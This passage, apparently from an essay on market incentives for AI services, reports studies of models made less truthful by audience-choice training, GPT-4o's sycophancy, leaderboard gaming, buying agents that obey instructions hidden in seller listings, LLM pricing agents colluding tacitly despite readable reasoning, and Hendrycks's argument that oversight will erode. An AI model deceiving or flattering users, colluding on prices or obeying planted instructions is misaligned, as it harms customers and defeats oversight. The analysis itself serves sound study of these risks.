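| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch left out what a watch case was made of, while the trained model's pitch described it as soft, flexible silicone. There was nothing about silicone in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could reward the attractive detail but couldn't find out that it was false.

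People responded similarly when El and Zou showed them pairs of sales pitches by Llama, preferring the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

However, the evidence for more deception in sales is weaker than it looks. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's summary is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, that means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The summary pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss as chance, but Llama's false posts became rarer while its posts grew more popular.

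It is also unclear how much of the change came from the audience's choices. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but won hardly any more customers, which looks more like a side effect of training than a reward for lying. El and Zou mainly compare the trained models with untrained ones. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would also be useful. I think the experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful, but not that it usually will.

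### Approval and flattery

A case from a real product involved far more users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several *reward signals*, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

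A small change in the weight of a signal can change which answer wins. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer starts to win when approval's weight passes about 29%, so several increases that each look harmless could together change the result.

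Users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of them and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it relied on the users' reactions. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI began to correct the problem, and the next day it started restoring the old version.

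The explanation comes from OpenAI, which didn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. But it is plausible, and it fits the company's first account, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 thread on its user forum). A person can rate praise for her business plan within seconds, but it may take a year to find out that the plan was bad.

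### Choosing by rank

Customers who can't judge quality themselves may rely on a public ranking. The best-known one for language models in early 2025 was Chatbot Arena. A visitor typed a question, two unnamed models answered it, and the visitor voted for the better answer. The site turned millions of these votes into scores. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that hiding the names kept the votes unbiased, but that developers might fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

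In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering 2 million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions of a model would help a company get a higher score even if the versions were all the same. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck typically moves a measured score by about 10 points in either direction. A single test will give 1,200 on average, while the best of 27 tests will average about 1,220.

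Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of a winning score is luck, and a company that can test only once has less chance to be lucky. Companies also have good reasons to compare different versions, and the better one may deserve its higher rank.

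Training on questions from the site helped too. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Not every developer could get this data. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 freely downloadable models together received less than a third.

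Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models also competed on the site, and they disclose this. That is a reason to check their figures, but anyone with access to the site could repeat the test with identical copies. The difficulty for a market of AI services is that a ranking concentrates attention. A developer has to satisfy many different people if a thousand customers judge services separately, but only has to do well in the ranking if they all consult the same one.

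### When programs do the buying

Buying programs could compare more offers than a person has time for. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study mostly by researchers at Microsoft, built a simulated market to see whether they would. Programs acting for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions, and paid for an order. Other programs answered for the businesses. A typical customer wanted certain dishes and also, for example, outdoor seating. Her gain from an order was:

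gain = value of having the whole request met − price

If the order left out a dish or the restaurant had no outdoor seating, the value was zero, and she simply lost the price.

When the market gave each buying program the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible gain. When the programs had to search for themselves, most models did worse if the search returned more results. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

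Buying programs also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever took the third. Even GPT-4.1, which had the weakest preference for first offers, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%.

Taking the first acceptable offer is what Simon called satisficing, and it's sensible when waiting would do harm. But these programs had instructions to find the lowest price, and they could easily ask for another offer. Suppose two restaurants can each make a meal for 8. One charges 12 and replies first, while the other charges 10 and replies second. If 80 of 100 buying programs take the first offer and the rest take the second, the faster restaurant makes a profit of 320 and the cheaper one makes 40. The cheaper restaurant would gain more from buying a faster computer than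 from cutting its price again, and customers would get quicker replies they hadn't asked for.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding instructions in their descriptions for the buying program to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but businesses that hid instructions often received every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models. Better buying programs can therefore reduce the reward for cheating. However, the programs in this market couldn't learn from bad purchases, and newer models may not have these weaknesses.

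If the market continued, sellers would have time to find buyers' remaining weaknesses. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of buying programs, without any agreement between them. Akerlof and Shiller expected the same of businesses that sell to people.

### When programs set the prices

A seller who uses a program to set prices can easily see how much profit it makes. If he keeps the most profitable program, he may select one that avoids competing on price, even though he never asked for that.

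Suppose two shops sell the same lamp. If they compete hard, each earns 100 a day. If both raise their prices, each earns 120. A shop that then undercuts the other earns 180 for one day, until its rival notices and both go back to 100. The undercutting shop earns an extra 60 on the first day and loses 20 on every later day, so the gain is gone after three more days. A pricing program that looks further ahead than that will keep the high price. Two such programs can do this without communicating, whereas competition law has mostly dealt with companies that make an agreement.

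Economists had already seen simpler programs learn by trial and error to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that those programs often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models don't have to learn from scratch. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing programs built on GPT-4 soon kept prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Small changes in the wording of the programs' instructions affected how high prices went.

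More recent models can do this too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and examined whether people could catch collusion by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intention accurately. But the model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices also kept them above the competitive level, so Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard.

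These markets are much simpler than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that studies have typically used identical or nearly identical programs, whereas real companies have different models, instructions and information. A shop can't rely on a rival to match its high price if the rival's program works differently. This objection may be weaker in a market of AI services, because so many of them run on the same few models.

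### The pressure towards autonomy

A service that needs no supervision is usually cheaper and faster than one that does. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, builds a much larger argument on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from each other.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and modify what they already have.
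3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition will favour agents that need less oversight. After months without a mistake, companies will stop checking, and then they will hand over broader tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
5. Agents with weaker constraints will do better because they have more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and more.
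6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and people may lose control of them.

The first three premises are the standard conditions for natural selection, and AI services meet them. Web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, meet them too, so we can't tell from these premises which traits will spread.

The fourth premise is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose a service pays a company's invoices for $1 each. It gets 1% of them wrong. If an employee checks every payment, that costs another $5 and reduces the errors to 0.2%. Checking is worthwhile when:

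loss from an error × fall in the error rate > cost of checking

Here the company should run the check when an error would cost more than $5 / 0.008, or $625. If the service improves and makes a tenth as many errors, with or without the check, the threshold rises to $6,250. So as the service improves, a sensible company will leave larger payments unchecked.

The company may be right to stop checking, since checking everything can waste money, but it may also be wrong about the error rate. If the service makes one mistake in every thousand payments, its first 500 payments have a 61% chance of containing none. A manager who stops checking after 500 good payments has learned very little about rare mistakes, which may be the expensive ones.

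A service can also work unsupervised and still have a limited goal, as a dishwasher does. Hendrycks's argument depends on companies going further and giving agents open-ended tasks. He thinks they will, because telling an agent to produce a new advertising campaign is easier than describing the campaign. If he is right, a market that began with limited services might not keep them limited, which would weaken the argument from markets. Drexler expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, but neither he nor Hendrycks had data on what buyers would choose.

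Buyers value reliability as well as low prices. A hospital may prefer a slower service that asks before it acts, and a provider that gives its agents too much freedom may lose such customers. But this preference rewards reliable services only as far as customers can tell which ones are reliable, and it doesn't protect people who are harmed by errors but aren't customers. If an invoice service pays the wrong supplier, the right one may have to wait months for the money, even though it didn't choose the service.

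The law can answer part of the fifth premise. Hendrycks imagines an agent that breaks the law whenever the fines don't exceed the profits. If an illegal act earns $1,000 and the authorities catch one case in ten, the fine has to be above $10,000 to make the act unprofitable on average. With a high enough fine, the agent with more options gains no advantage from the extra ones, because they lose money on average.

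Selection may also be weak. Profitable firms often grow no faster than others, and a service with a small advantage could take a long time to win a market. By the replicator rule, a type that starts with 1% of the market and has a 1% advantage in fitness needs 462 rounds to reach half. Hendrycks counts in generations rather than years, and thinks AI generations could be very short. If a round lasts a year, 462 rounds take more than four centuries, but if it lasts a day, they take 15 months. Selection would be slower with human customers who renew a contract once a year than with buying programs that choose again for every task.

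Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development looks more like domestication than natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and developers and customers can likewise keep the obedient AIs, even in a ruthless market. I think this is a good reply to the fear that AI services will become aggressive, but it is less reassuring about flattery and deception. Breeders also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked their looks, and the flattering version of GPT-4o came from the same kind of selection.

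Boudry accepts part of the evolutionary argument. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in computers and in nature. He disagrees with other researchers mainly about how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that when damage might be irreversible, uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions. Their argument is a reason to watch whether markets move from breeder to ecosystem settings, but it isn't evidence that they will.

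The conclusion has another problem. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI to spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends, and he says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. The power loom, which replaced hand weavers, would also be selfish by that definition. A market may well favour such AIs, but it would take a separate argument to show that they would deceive people or seek power.

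### Changing what pays

Customers reward what they can observe, so one remedy is to let them observe more. A customer who buys a software repair can run tests on it and refuse to pay if it fails. Rankings can improve too. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process.

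Rewarding one measured quality can harm others, though. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991) that paying people more for the measured part of a job gives them a reason to neglect the rest. A repair service paid for passing tests may leave code that no one can maintain. Sometimes a flat fee is better than a reward for the one thing that is easy to count.

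Warranties let customers tell good services from bad ones without inspecting the work. Suppose two services charge $30 for a repair that costs them $10. One fails 2% of the time and the other 20%. If both promise to pay $100 for every failure, the promise costs the first an average of $2 per repair and the second $20. The first still makes $18 and the second makes nothing, so only the good service gains by offering the warranty. The customer must be able to prove that the repair failed, and someone must be able to pay her. If an AI service has no money of its own, its owner or an insurer would have to pay.

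A warranty covers only the customer, but liability law can make a service's owner pay for harm to other people, such as the supplier who didn't get paid. The owner then has the same reason to check payments as if the loss were his own. In the earlier example, he would pay for checking if an error did more than $625 of harm. If victims claimed only one time in ten, he would pay for it only if the harm was above $6,250.

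Audits can uncover things that customers and victims never notice. An auditor could compare a sample of sales pitches with the products, as El and Zou had GPT-4o do. They note that American consumer law already forbids deceptive selling. An audit finds frequent lies easily, but small changes in how often they occur are hard to detect. To be reasonably sure that false claims had risen from 2.28% to 2.60%, an auditor would need almost 19,000 pitches from before the change and as many from after it. Lee and Park's findings suggest that an auditor trying to catch pricing programs that collude should study the prices they charge as well as their written reasons.

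Reputation discourages bad work because customers who find out about it go elsewhere. This works well for large providers, which have a name to lose and many products that depend on it. OpenAI had strong reasons to withdraw the flattering model quickly, whether or not its users had started to leave. Reputation works less well for small AI services, which cost little to launch. Suppose a service can make $50 by cheating its customers but would then lose $5 a month in future sales. If it would otherwise have stayed in business for two years, it loses $120, more than it gained. But if its owner can close it and open another under a new name for $20, cheating is profitable. A marketplace could require a deposit of several hundred dollars from every new service and keep the money if the service cheats. But some honest newcomers couldn't afford the deposit, and the market would lose any new ideas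 they had.
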